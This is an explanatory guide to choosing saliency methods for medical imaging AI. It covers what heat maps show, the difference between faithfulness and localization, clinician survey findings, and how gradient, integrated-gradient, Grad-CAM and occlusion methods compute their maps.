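# Choosing a saliency method for clinical imaging: properties, tests and limits

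## What saliency maps are and how clinical imaging uses them

A saliency map is an overlay on a medical image that scores each region by its influence on an AI model's output. Viewing software usually shows the scores as colors, with red for the most influential regions, and many radiologists know the maps as heat maps. The maps exist because the neural networks that classify medical images don't explain their answers. Researchers call the algorithms that compute the maps saliency methods, or attribution methods.

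A patient in intensive care may, for example, have a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The patient cannot stand, so a radiographer takes the chest radiograph with the patient lying down, which makes the leaked air harder to see. Software processes the radiograph and returns a score for pneumothorax, such as 87 out of 100, and a copy of the image with part of the right lung colored red.

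Hospitals already use such software. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product that covers ten chest findings, gives each a likelihood from 1% to 100%, and marks and labels the suspect area. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied Fujifilm's CXR-AID at the University of Tokyo Hospital. CXR-AID also colors the film, but its heat map does not name the finding. A red patch can mean a nodule, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) or a pneumothorax, and the physician has to work out which.

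### What the classifier returns and what the map adds

An image classifier takes in a whole image as a grid of brightness values. Layers of arithmetic reduce the grid to one raw score for each finding the classifier covers, and a final function converts each raw score to a number from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold using cases with known answers, and the software flags every finding whose final score is above it.

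A classifier's score of 0.87 may not mean an 87% chance of disease. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on films from one American hospital and ran them on films from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one classifier still ranked films for edema, excess fluid in the lungs, fairly well. Given one film with edema and one without, it scored the film with edema higher about 83% of the time. But with the threshold from the training hospital, it flagged under 1% of the edema cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at the training hospital.

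A classifier's score also doesn't show where in the image a finding is. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) trained chest classifiers on 223,414 radiographs whose labels recorded only whether each finding was present, with no outlines. A saliency method takes a trained classifier like these and calculates a value for each pixel or patch of a single radiograph, for instance by tracing gradients back through the network or by covering parts of the image and recording how the score changes. The result is a local explanation, which explains one output for one image, whereas a global explanation describes a model's behavior over many patients. Most methods give a separate map for each finding, so the pneumothorax and effusion maps of the same radiograph can look quite different. Eigen-CAM is an exception because it ignores which finding is in question.

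The map and the score are not fully independent. In many networks, Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method that gives a coarse map, starts from a grid of positive and negative evidence. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks whose last step averages over the image, the values in this grid add up to the raw score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. A radiologist who sees a high score and then a bright map has in effect seen the same evidence twice, the second time laid out across the image.

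Boxes and outlines come from a different kind of model, called a detector. Developers train it on films where experts have drawn boxes or outlines around lesions, and it produces its own on new films. The location is part of the model's answer, and anyone with a CT scan of the patient can check it. Like a heat map, a box can appear beside a score. hChestXR, a product in routine use in the emergency department of a Turkish hospital, shows a colored box with a confidence score from 1 to 100, according to the 2026 study *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. The box there also serves as a local explanation, since it shows the physician where to look for that one output.

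A saliency map should also show what drove the classifier. Wienholt and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a method traces a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) perfectly, but the classifier relied on something elsewhere in the film. The method then explains the classifier's decision poorly, even though it segments the effusion well.

Commercial heat maps blur the distinction between where disease is probable and what affected the model's score. Ho and colleagues describe the Lunit heat map as indicating the probability of each abnormality, and Nakamura and colleagues describe a color scale that runs from blue for low probability to red for high. The two kinds of map can look identical on screen, so a hospital will have to ask the vendor which one it is buying.

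### Three statements behind one colored region

A red patch over the right lung invites three statements:

- the model used this area
- the disease is in this area
- the diagnosis is right

People who work with chest X-ray software express views close to all of them. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. One AI expert said, "Heatmap shows what the AI is looking at." A radiologist treated a flag as a suggestion of where to look, saying, "If it flags something I didn't see, I'll recheck that spot." Another radiologist thought newly graduated doctors were more likely to trust the output without question, which amounts to assuming the diagnosis is right.

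Faithfulness is how well a saliency map shows which parts of an image the model used. Testing it requires experiments on the model, such as removing the marked region and measuring the change in the score. Nobody can judge it just by looking at the image.

Localization is how well the area marked by the map matches the diseased area outlined by experts. One common measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the experts' outline. On 520 findings from Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for the better of their two classifiers. Radiologists who marked the most representative point on the same findings reached 0.888.

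Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a clinician would expect to see marked. It is the only one of these properties that a physician can judge at the workstation, without a reference outline or access to the model, so it is easily used in place of the others. But it is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right, which depends on the classifier's score and the patient's true condition. Chapagai and colleagues found that between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the classifier and the hospital. They also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, with 1 meaning no concentration. For one classifier, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and wrong flags. This measure is a crude substitute for a clinician's judgment, but the result shows that a map can highlight a sensible region even when the classifier is wrong.

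Terminology varies between publications, so a buyer comparing documents should check how each one defines its terms. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses "fidelity" for faithfulness. It defines plausibility as agreement with reference labels from human experts and measures it by overlap with the lesion, which makes it nearly the same as localization. But a map can be plausible to a clinician and still localize poorly. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists tend to outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while saliency maps typically mark only the edges that best separate large hearts from normal ones. A cardiologist might find such a map reasonable, even though it would score badly on overlap.

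Real and imagined cases show that some of the three statements can be true while others are false. Wienholt and colleagues show a chest X-ray that their classifiers wrongly labeled as pneumothorax. Four explanation methods all marked the chest tube, the drain that physicians insert to treat a pneumothorax. The tube is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

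They also imagine a data set in which every film with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every film without one carries "L", and a classifier that relies on the letters alone. Method A marks the letter, while method B marks bone at random and sometimes hits the fracture by luck. Method B would win a contest judged on localization, and a radiologist would probably find its maps more natural too.

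Nakamura and colleagues report two kinds of error from practice. CXR-AID produced false positives in 19 of 340 half-chests without pneumothorax, and in 10 of them the heat map marked a fold of skin. The reviewers also counted one large pneumothorax, a pocket of air trapped inside a hazy region, as missed. The heat map covered that region but did not distinguish the air from the haze around it.

| What the map marks | Model used the area | Disease is in the area | Diagnosis is right |
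|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, no pneumothorax on the film | Yes | No | No |
| Letter "R", fracture elsewhere on the film | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random bone that happens to contain the fracture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skin fold, no pneumothorax on the film | Unknown | No | No |
| Hazy region that contains trapped air | Unknown | Yes | No |

The "unknown" entries describe the usual situation in a hospital. A CT scan shows where the disease is, but not what the software used to reach its result.

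### Why the choice of method matters

Two saliency methods can mark different areas for the same model and the same image. Wienholt and colleagues applied three of them to one chest classifier and found average hit rates of 0.376 for Grad-CAM, 0.325 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.303 for Eigen-CAM. The peaks must have fallen in different places on at least some films, since the classifier and the films were the same each time. The order also changed with the finding. Grad-CAM led clearly for edema, at 0.650 against 0.471 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.518 for Eigen-CAM, while Eigen-CAM had the highest rate for lung lesions, although the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark with similar results, in which the same three methods pointed to the lesion with scores of 0.41, 0.30 and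 0.35, respectively.

Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP, which define influence in other ways. On their convolutional network, the older and more common design, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about which maps concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed only weakly with either. On their vision transformer, a newer design, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, while Grad-CAM agreed little with either (correlations of 0.08 to 0.22). So a method's good behavior on one model does not justify the same confidence in it on another, a claim also made in the title of the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026).

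A vendor could replace the saliency method in a software update and change the maps radiologists see without changing any of the scores. Most users see only one map, so they would have nothing to compare it with. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practicing radiologists, that when two maps conflict, readers should not pick the one that fits their own reading. Doing so only confirms what they already believed. They advise checking the quantitative validation data and raising the conflict with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team.

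### Who takes part in the choice

The radiologist interprets the image, signs the report and has to decide quickly whether a colored region deserves a second look. Other physicians, especially in emergency departments and intensive care, may act on the software's output before a radiologist has seen the image. The developer builds the model, usually picks the saliency method, and can use the maps internally to look for shortcuts the model has learned. The vendor, sometimes the same company, decides what the viewer shows and writes the documentation that users depend on.

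A hospital's AI committee, or its equivalent, decides whether to buy the product and can insist on tests with local films. The regulator decides whether the product may be sold. Durak and colleagues note that in the United States the FDA regulates software that analyzes medical images as a medical device, whatever explanation features it offers. The patient seldom sees the map but bears the consequences of the reading. In the European Union, the AI Act's individual right to an explanation of an automated decision does not apply to medical devices.

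### Where the maps appear today

Saliency maps are common in research papers. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to radiologic images of cancer. In 305 of these, researchers added the explanation after training the model. The most common approach, used in 163 studies, was visualization, which includes saliency maps. Only 45 of the 371 studies reported building the result into a decision support system, and few reached clinical use. In dental imaging, the 2026 review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of an explanation method, 36 of which were Grad-CAM.

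These reviews selected studies because they contained explanations, so they are weak evidence about medical imaging AI as a whole. Durak and colleagues cite a broader survey of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning and were published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured its quality. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, found that 15 of 20 studies of point-of-care imaging AI did not mention explanations and only two showed them to clinical users.

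The trade outlet AuntMinnie reports in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026) that the FDA authorized 1,430 AI devices through 2025, including 1,094 in radiology. It authorized 331 of the 1,430 in 2025 alone. Many imaging products show no map. Triage software, for example, moves a suspicious scan up the worklist without marking the image. Products that do mark the image display results differently from vendor to vendor, and some offer more than one display. According to the 2025 study *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Lunit INSIGHT CXR can show its result as a heat map or a grayscale map, each with a score from 0 to 100 for every finding.

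## Deciding who will read the explanation and for what decision

A hospital choosing between displays first needs to decide what the display is for. *Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance*, a paper on the EMPAIA initiative in digital pathology, argues that a team must define the recipient, the situation and the goal before it can select an explanation method or measure its quality. Developers have often skipped this step. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 articles on medical image analysis and concluded that the techniques were designed with little regard for the people who will use them.

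Job titles are a poor guide to what people need from an explanation, so it makes more sense to start from their objectives. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) lists several, such as improving a model, complying with regulations, deciding how to act on an output, justifying that action and contesting a decision. Several people can share an objective. One person can also have more than one, such as a radiologist who reads films with a product and sits on the committee that decides whether to renew it.

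### Six jobs for an explanation

A physician who sees a model's pneumonia flag has to accept or override it, and a saliency map can help if it reveals when the model has gone wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) requires that a map for clinical use faithfully reflect the model's decision process and that users be able to judge its plausibility. Plausibility helps the physician only if the map is faithful. Color over the shoulder on a faithful map is a good reason to doubt the flag, but on an unfaithful map it may mean only that the saliency method failed, and the physician may override a correct finding.

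Faithfulness still isn't enough for this job, because maps for wrong findings must also tend to look different from maps for correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues found that they don't always look different.

Directing a radiologist's eye to a lesion requires less insight into the model. A radiologist who might overlook a small nodule needs a mark on it, and it matters little whether the classifier used the nodule itself or the tissue beside it. The marked area must be small enough to narrow the search. The display should also name the finding, which the CXR-AID heat map does not. Buyers should ask how often the map leaves a lesion unmarked, since radiologists may search the uncolored parts of the film less carefully.

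A developer looking for faults before release will often learn most from odd maps, like the ones that marked a chest tube on a film without a pneumothorax. The map therefore has to be faithful even where it looks odd. Smoothing it or trimming it to the lungs might please a radiologist but could hide the fault. The developer can spend hours on the work, run hundreds of films and repeat an experiment when the result is unclear. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* points out that people who know the local setting are often better than developers at noticing errors. A radiographer, for example, might recognize at once that a marked letter comes from one particular X-ray room.

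Comparing products before purchase is hard because each combines a model, a saliency method and a color scale, and any of the three can make one map look neater than another. The committee needs maps of the same local films for the same findings, and an explanation from each vendor of what the colors represent. Even then, the maps won't show which product misses fewer cases. Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard that would make the comparison easier. It lists the explanation method, its audience and task, the model it explains, known failures and test results.

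Once a tool is in use, somebody has to audit it, for instance after the hospital replaces a scanner. Maps can help only if they stay the same when nothing important has changed. The method must therefore be deterministic, giving the same map every time for the same image, model and label, and the hospital has to record the software version. Harmless differences between images should also leave the map mostly unchanged. When Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms, the heat maps changed noticeably although the model's accuracy remained stable, so an auditor who relied on those maps would have raised false alarms.

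A physician may want to show a patient where the disease is or explain what the software contributed. To show the location, the physician can point to the lesion on the scan, and a saliency map is worth adding only if it localizes well. To explain the software's contribution, the physician needs a faithful map and has to tell the patient that the colors do not outline the disease.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three neural networks that researchers trained to grade dementia from MRI scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. A patient who saw one of these maps might wrongly assume that the colored regions were the damaged ones, although LIME marked partly different regions for another network with similar accuracy. Hildt also reports that ethicists disagree about whether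 explanations improve informed consent and the doctor-patient relationship, and that there is little data to settle the matter.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want*, an early study of clinicians' wishes. Six worked in intensive care and four in emergency medicine. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and used two imaginary cases, neither involving images. In one, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the other, a triage score put a patient who seemed well into a high-risk category.

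The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features of the patient had driven the prediction, how certain the model was, and where it was likely to perform poorly. They could accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it did badly. They liked seeing examples of similar patients when working out a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where time was too short. An explanation also had to help them decide what to do next. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, is no use if the follow-up is the same at every age.

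A saliency map meets only part of this request. It can mark the base of the left lung, but it doesn't show whether the haze, the sharp edge or the texture there raised the score, or how certain the model was. The sample was small, and the researchers chose people who already knew about machine learning tools. In later interviews for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025), clinicians were generally positive about AI tools but concerned about how the tools would fit into their workflow.

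Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, put 30 questions to 26 radiologists and 20 residents who worked with several kinds of imaging. Among residents, 65% thought heat maps helped to make a model explainable, as did 79% of senior radiologists (those with more than ten years of experience). More in each group (70% and 86%) wanted the model to base its predictions on clinically relevant features.

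Among the senior radiologists, 86% wanted standardized scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast imaging, while none of the residents did. There were only about 14 senior radiologists, and the gap is so wide that the two groups may have understood the option differently.

Of the 46 respondents, 42 said they needed explainability to trust a model, but most also said that a model without explanations could enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Perhaps they distinguished between trusting a model and using it. Most wanted AI to manage the workflow, do routine tasks and flag urgent findings, and very few wanted help with rare or difficult cases. Although 86% of the senior radiologists worried about bias in the data or training, only half thought that an explainable model would be better at revealing it. The other half were unsure, which matters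 if a hospital plans to have its radiologists use saliency maps for an audit.

Heat maps did much worse when physicians saw examples of them next to other displays. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, whom they describe as physicians although five were medical students. Most (88%) agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The respondents rated eight kinds of explanation, and no explanation, from 1 to 5 on four questions. A box around the finding plus a written report scored highest on all four.

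| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

On three of the four questions, the heat map scored below no explanation at all.

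Wagner and Schlippe also showed each participant one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each display. Across all displays, 50% of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, but even with the popular combination of box and report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. These figures are a reason for caution about AI advice in general, but a weak basis for ranking displays. Each display was tested with only two cases per participant, and the heat maps and written reports came from different image collections, so some of the differences may be due to the cases. Only about four of the 33 participants worked in radiology.

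Surgeons were also lukewarm about saliency maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries. The surgeons looked at a still image from pituitary surgery, on which AI had outlined the anatomy, and rated five displays that could accompany the outlines. The saliency map had the lowest mean score, 3.62. A map of the model's certainty scored 4.18, and a certainty percentage for each structure scored 4.08. A score for how closely the scene resembled the training images got 3.80 and a display of similar images got 3.68, but neither mean differed significantly from the saliency map's.

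The surgeons' comments explain the result better than the scores do. One pointed out that a saliency map shows where the model is "looking" but not whether it is confident. Another complained that the map emphasized the most obvious boundaries over the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous. One asked whether 75% certainty was good enough to drill next to the carotid artery, and some found the certainty map too cluttered for live surgery.

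Khan and colleagues drew the displays by hand, so the surgeons were judging the idea of a saliency map, not the output of a real method. The outlines also showed them where each structure was. A radiologist with only an unmarked film and a score would have more to gain from a map.

The surveys disagree about heat maps partly because their questions differed. Radiologists can tick "heat maps" on a list of helpful features without preferring them to a box or a written report. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but only if its accuracy improved and the map came with more detail.

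### How far stated wishes can guide the choice

A display that clinicians like can still lead them into mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge AI findings on chest radiographs. Each participant saw 80 images, 20 with each of four displays: a written explanation, a saliency map, both together, or neither. Afterwards they ranked the written explanation first on average and the saliency map last, just behind no explanation.

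When the AI was wrong, however, participants' accuracy was 6.2% lower with the written explanation than with the saliency map. The written explanation, their favorite display, had encouraged overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Across all cases, the four displays did not differ significantly.

Participants in a study by Kayser and colleagues thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the researchers had given all the models the same accuracy. A purchasing committee that asks its radiologists which product seems more accurate could easily end up buying the one with the better display, even if it is no more accurate.

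In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, physicians disliked heat maps and also made the most false diagnoses with them, so unpopular displays are not necessarily safer. The study by Kayser and colleagues deserves more weight because it had more participants and far more cases per display, but the two studies together suggest only that popularity is a poor predictor of performance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, with a median of only ten clinicians per study. Of the 22 studies that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful, 20 had positive results. Only six studies tested safety, for example by including wrong AI predictions on purpose, and two of those had positive results. These counts cover various kinds of explanation, not only saliency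 maps. The review also describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did. A radiologist who says a map is clear may therefore still misread it.

Clinicians are the best source of information about their own work. They know how long they have for each film, which findings they are afraid of missing, and whom they have to convince. They can also tell a designer when a display hides the part of the image they need to see. But they can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, and people who have been misled usually don't know it. A team should therefore interview clinicians to work out what the map has to do, then run tests to find a method that does it.

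### A requirement statement

Before looking at any methods, the team can write down the job in two sentences:

*[Reader] will use the map to decide [decision] within [time available]. If the map misleads them, [cost].*

- **Reader:** Give the person's role and experience, and say whether they read the image before seeing the AI result.
- **Decision:** Name a choice between actions, such as whether to order a CT scan. "To increase trust" is not a decision.
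- **Time available:** Count the time for one case, including any clicks needed to open the overlay. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants took 36.0 seconds per film without an explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map and 42.8 with a written explanation.
- **Cost of a misleading map:** Consider both a map that makes a wrong result look right and one that makes a right result look wrong.

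A team that needs a map for two jobs should write two statements. For a classifier that detects wrist fractures, they might look like this:

| | Emergency department | Development team |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Junior physician who has already read the film, with no radiologist on site | Engineer and radiologist working together |
| Decision | Whether to check a spot again before sending the patient home | Whether to retrain the model before release |
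| Time available | 20 seconds | One week for 300 films |
| Cost of a misleading map | A missed fracture, or an unnecessary cast | A model that relies on a shortcut reaches hospitals |

The emergency department most needs good localization, and a detector that draws a box around the fracture might serve it better than a saliency map. The development team needs faithfulness and should accept a slow method with ugly maps if the method passes the tests.

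## How the main saliency methods produce their maps

Saliency methods differ in how they measure each part of an image's influence on the model's score. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel, and integrated gradients adds up these responses between a reference image and the film. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid deep inside the network. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and rerun the model. The approach affects the map's resolution and computing time, and can prevent the map from marking some parts of a film.

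In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, and S(x) is the model's score for one finding.

### Gradients

The plain gradient method calculates how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

Mᵢ = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, that pixel's gradient is 0.2. The software runs the film forward through the network to get the score, then works backward through the layers to get every pixel's gradient at once.

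The resulting maps tend to look like scattered dots. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient varied sharply, although the model classified every version correctly. They suspect that many of the dots reflect meaningless local variation in the gradient, but they could not rule out that the scattered pixels matter to the network.

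Gradients also fail where the score has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-pixel example in which the score rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At a pixel value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the pixel produced the entire score.

The function that converts a raw score to a number from 0 to 1 has the same effect. For the common S-shaped function, the slope at a final score p is p × (1 − p), which is about 0.25 at 0.51 and 0.01 at 0.99. Other things being equal, the gradients would be about 25 times smaller for the more confident prediction. Taking the gradient of the raw score avoids this.

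SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the film, computing a gradient map, and averaging over n repetitions:

M̂ᵢ = (1/n) Σ Mᵢ(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 repetitions. SmoothGrad can also be added to other gradient-based methods (*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021). Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so their results show that the maps are cleaner, but not that they are more faithful. Noise at the recommended strength might also obscure the faint line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, so that SmoothGrad would be averaging maps of films on which the line is barely visible.

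Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Ordinary gradients pass backward only through the ReLUs that were active for this film. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at each ReLU, so it traces only the paths that raise the score.

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but they may hardly depend on the finding being explained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". A radiologist comparing a pneumothorax map with an effusion map would learn little if the two were that similar.

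### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients avoids the flat-score problem by comparing the film with a baseline, a reference image that is often all black. The software fades the baseline into the film in small steps and computes the gradients at each step. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

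Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the film). In the one-pixel example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the pixel changes by 2, so it receives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full score.

The pixel values add up to the difference between the film's score and the baseline's. If the film scores 0.87 and the black image 0.02, they add up to 0.85. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if necessary.

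Because the first factor in the formula is xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero, whatever its gradient. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, give the example of a fracture that appears on a radiograph as a black line in the bone. With a black baseline, integrated gradients marks the line as unimportant even if the model relied on it.

The table shows this for three imaginary pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. A negative gradient means darkening the pixel raises the fracture score. In practice the average gradient would change with the baseline, but the table keeps it fixed to show the effect of the first factor alone.

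| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient | Value with black baseline | Value with white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture line, fully black | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fracture line, nearly black | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Bright bone beside the line | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

With the black baseline, the map attributes the fracture prediction to the bone and treats the nearly black line as slight evidence against a fracture. The values still sum correctly, so checking the sum will not reveal the problem.

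Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. They consider black suitable for photographs, where it represents the absence of objects. On a chest radiograph, however, black represents air, and a pneumothorax detector is trained to detect air between the lung and the chest wall.

A baseline of zeros may not be black, because developers rescale images before passing them to the network. In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) clipped CT values to between −200 and 200 Hounsfield units, the standard scale of CT density, and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. Zero then represents any value of −200 or below, including all air, and water is 0.5. An air pocket in the neck would therefore get an attribution score of zero against that baseline.

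Another common step subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this with breast MRI in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. If an image has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2, white becomes 2, and zero is a medium gray. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would then ignore medium-gray tissue and could mark the black fracture line after all. A vendor should therefore describe the baseline in terms of the original image, such as "air" or "average gray", because "zero" is ambiguous.

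Some teams choose the baseline by testing candidates. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried zeros and the mean pixel value on 144 spare questions about chest films. They kept whichever baseline gave maps that overlapped better with experts' boxes, a criterion that rewards localization rather than faithfulness.

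### Grad-CAM and its grid

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the film to a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, equal to the average gradient of the raw score across its cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the raw score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

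L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they have the values 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A cell where they have the values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which the method sets to zero. On the finished map, areas that counted against the finding therefore look the same as areas that made no difference.

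Many networks shrink the image 32-fold in each direction by the last convolutional layer, so an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is 5 cm wide. A thin rim of air at the top of the lung then shares its cell with parts of the ribs and perhaps the collarbone, and Grad-CAM cannot show which of them the model used.

The software stretches the 49 values over the whole film and blends between them, which produces smooth blobs. Their soft edges come from the blending and don't show where the disease ends. A cell's value can also depend on pixels outside its square, because each layer combines information from neighboring areas.

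Some networks keep a finer grid, such as the VGG network used by Selvaraju and colleagues, which has 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. A larger input image also gives more cells, if the developer has trained the network for that size. Using an earlier layer is another option, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that this made the maps less specific to the class.

Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM use the same grid as Grad-CAM, with cells of the same size, but neither takes a plain average of the gradients. Grad-CAM++ counts only positive gradients and weights each cell separately, using higher-order derivatives, so that a pattern present in only a few cells is not averaged away. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's activation by the gradient at that cell, without averaging.

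### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is the easiest method to explain to a clinician. The software covers one patch of the film, runs the model again, and records how far the score falls:

Dₚ = S(x) − S(x with patch p covered)

The method then moves the patch and repeats. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels moved 16 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel film needs 14 × 14 = 196 runs, plus one for the uncovered film. Larger, overlapping patches give smoother maps. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used 64-pixel patches moved 8 pixels at a time for comparison, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs if the patch stays inside the film.

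Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a patient has fluid around both lungs, and either side alone is enough for an effusion score of 0.9. Covering only one side leaves the score at 0.9, so both sides get a value of zero, even though covering both would lower the score to 0.1.

RISE deals with this by covering many places at once, at random. It draws a 7 by 7 grid, leaves each cell visible with a probability of one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the film and shifts it by a random distance. After thousands of such masks, each pixel's value is

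Rᵢ ≈ [1 / (p × N)] × Σₘ S(x ⊙ m) × mᵢ

where N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a pixel is visible, x ⊙ m is the film multiplied by mask m, and mᵢ is 1 where the pixel is visible and 0 where it is covered. The enlarged masks also have values in between. Apart from that detail, the result is simply the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

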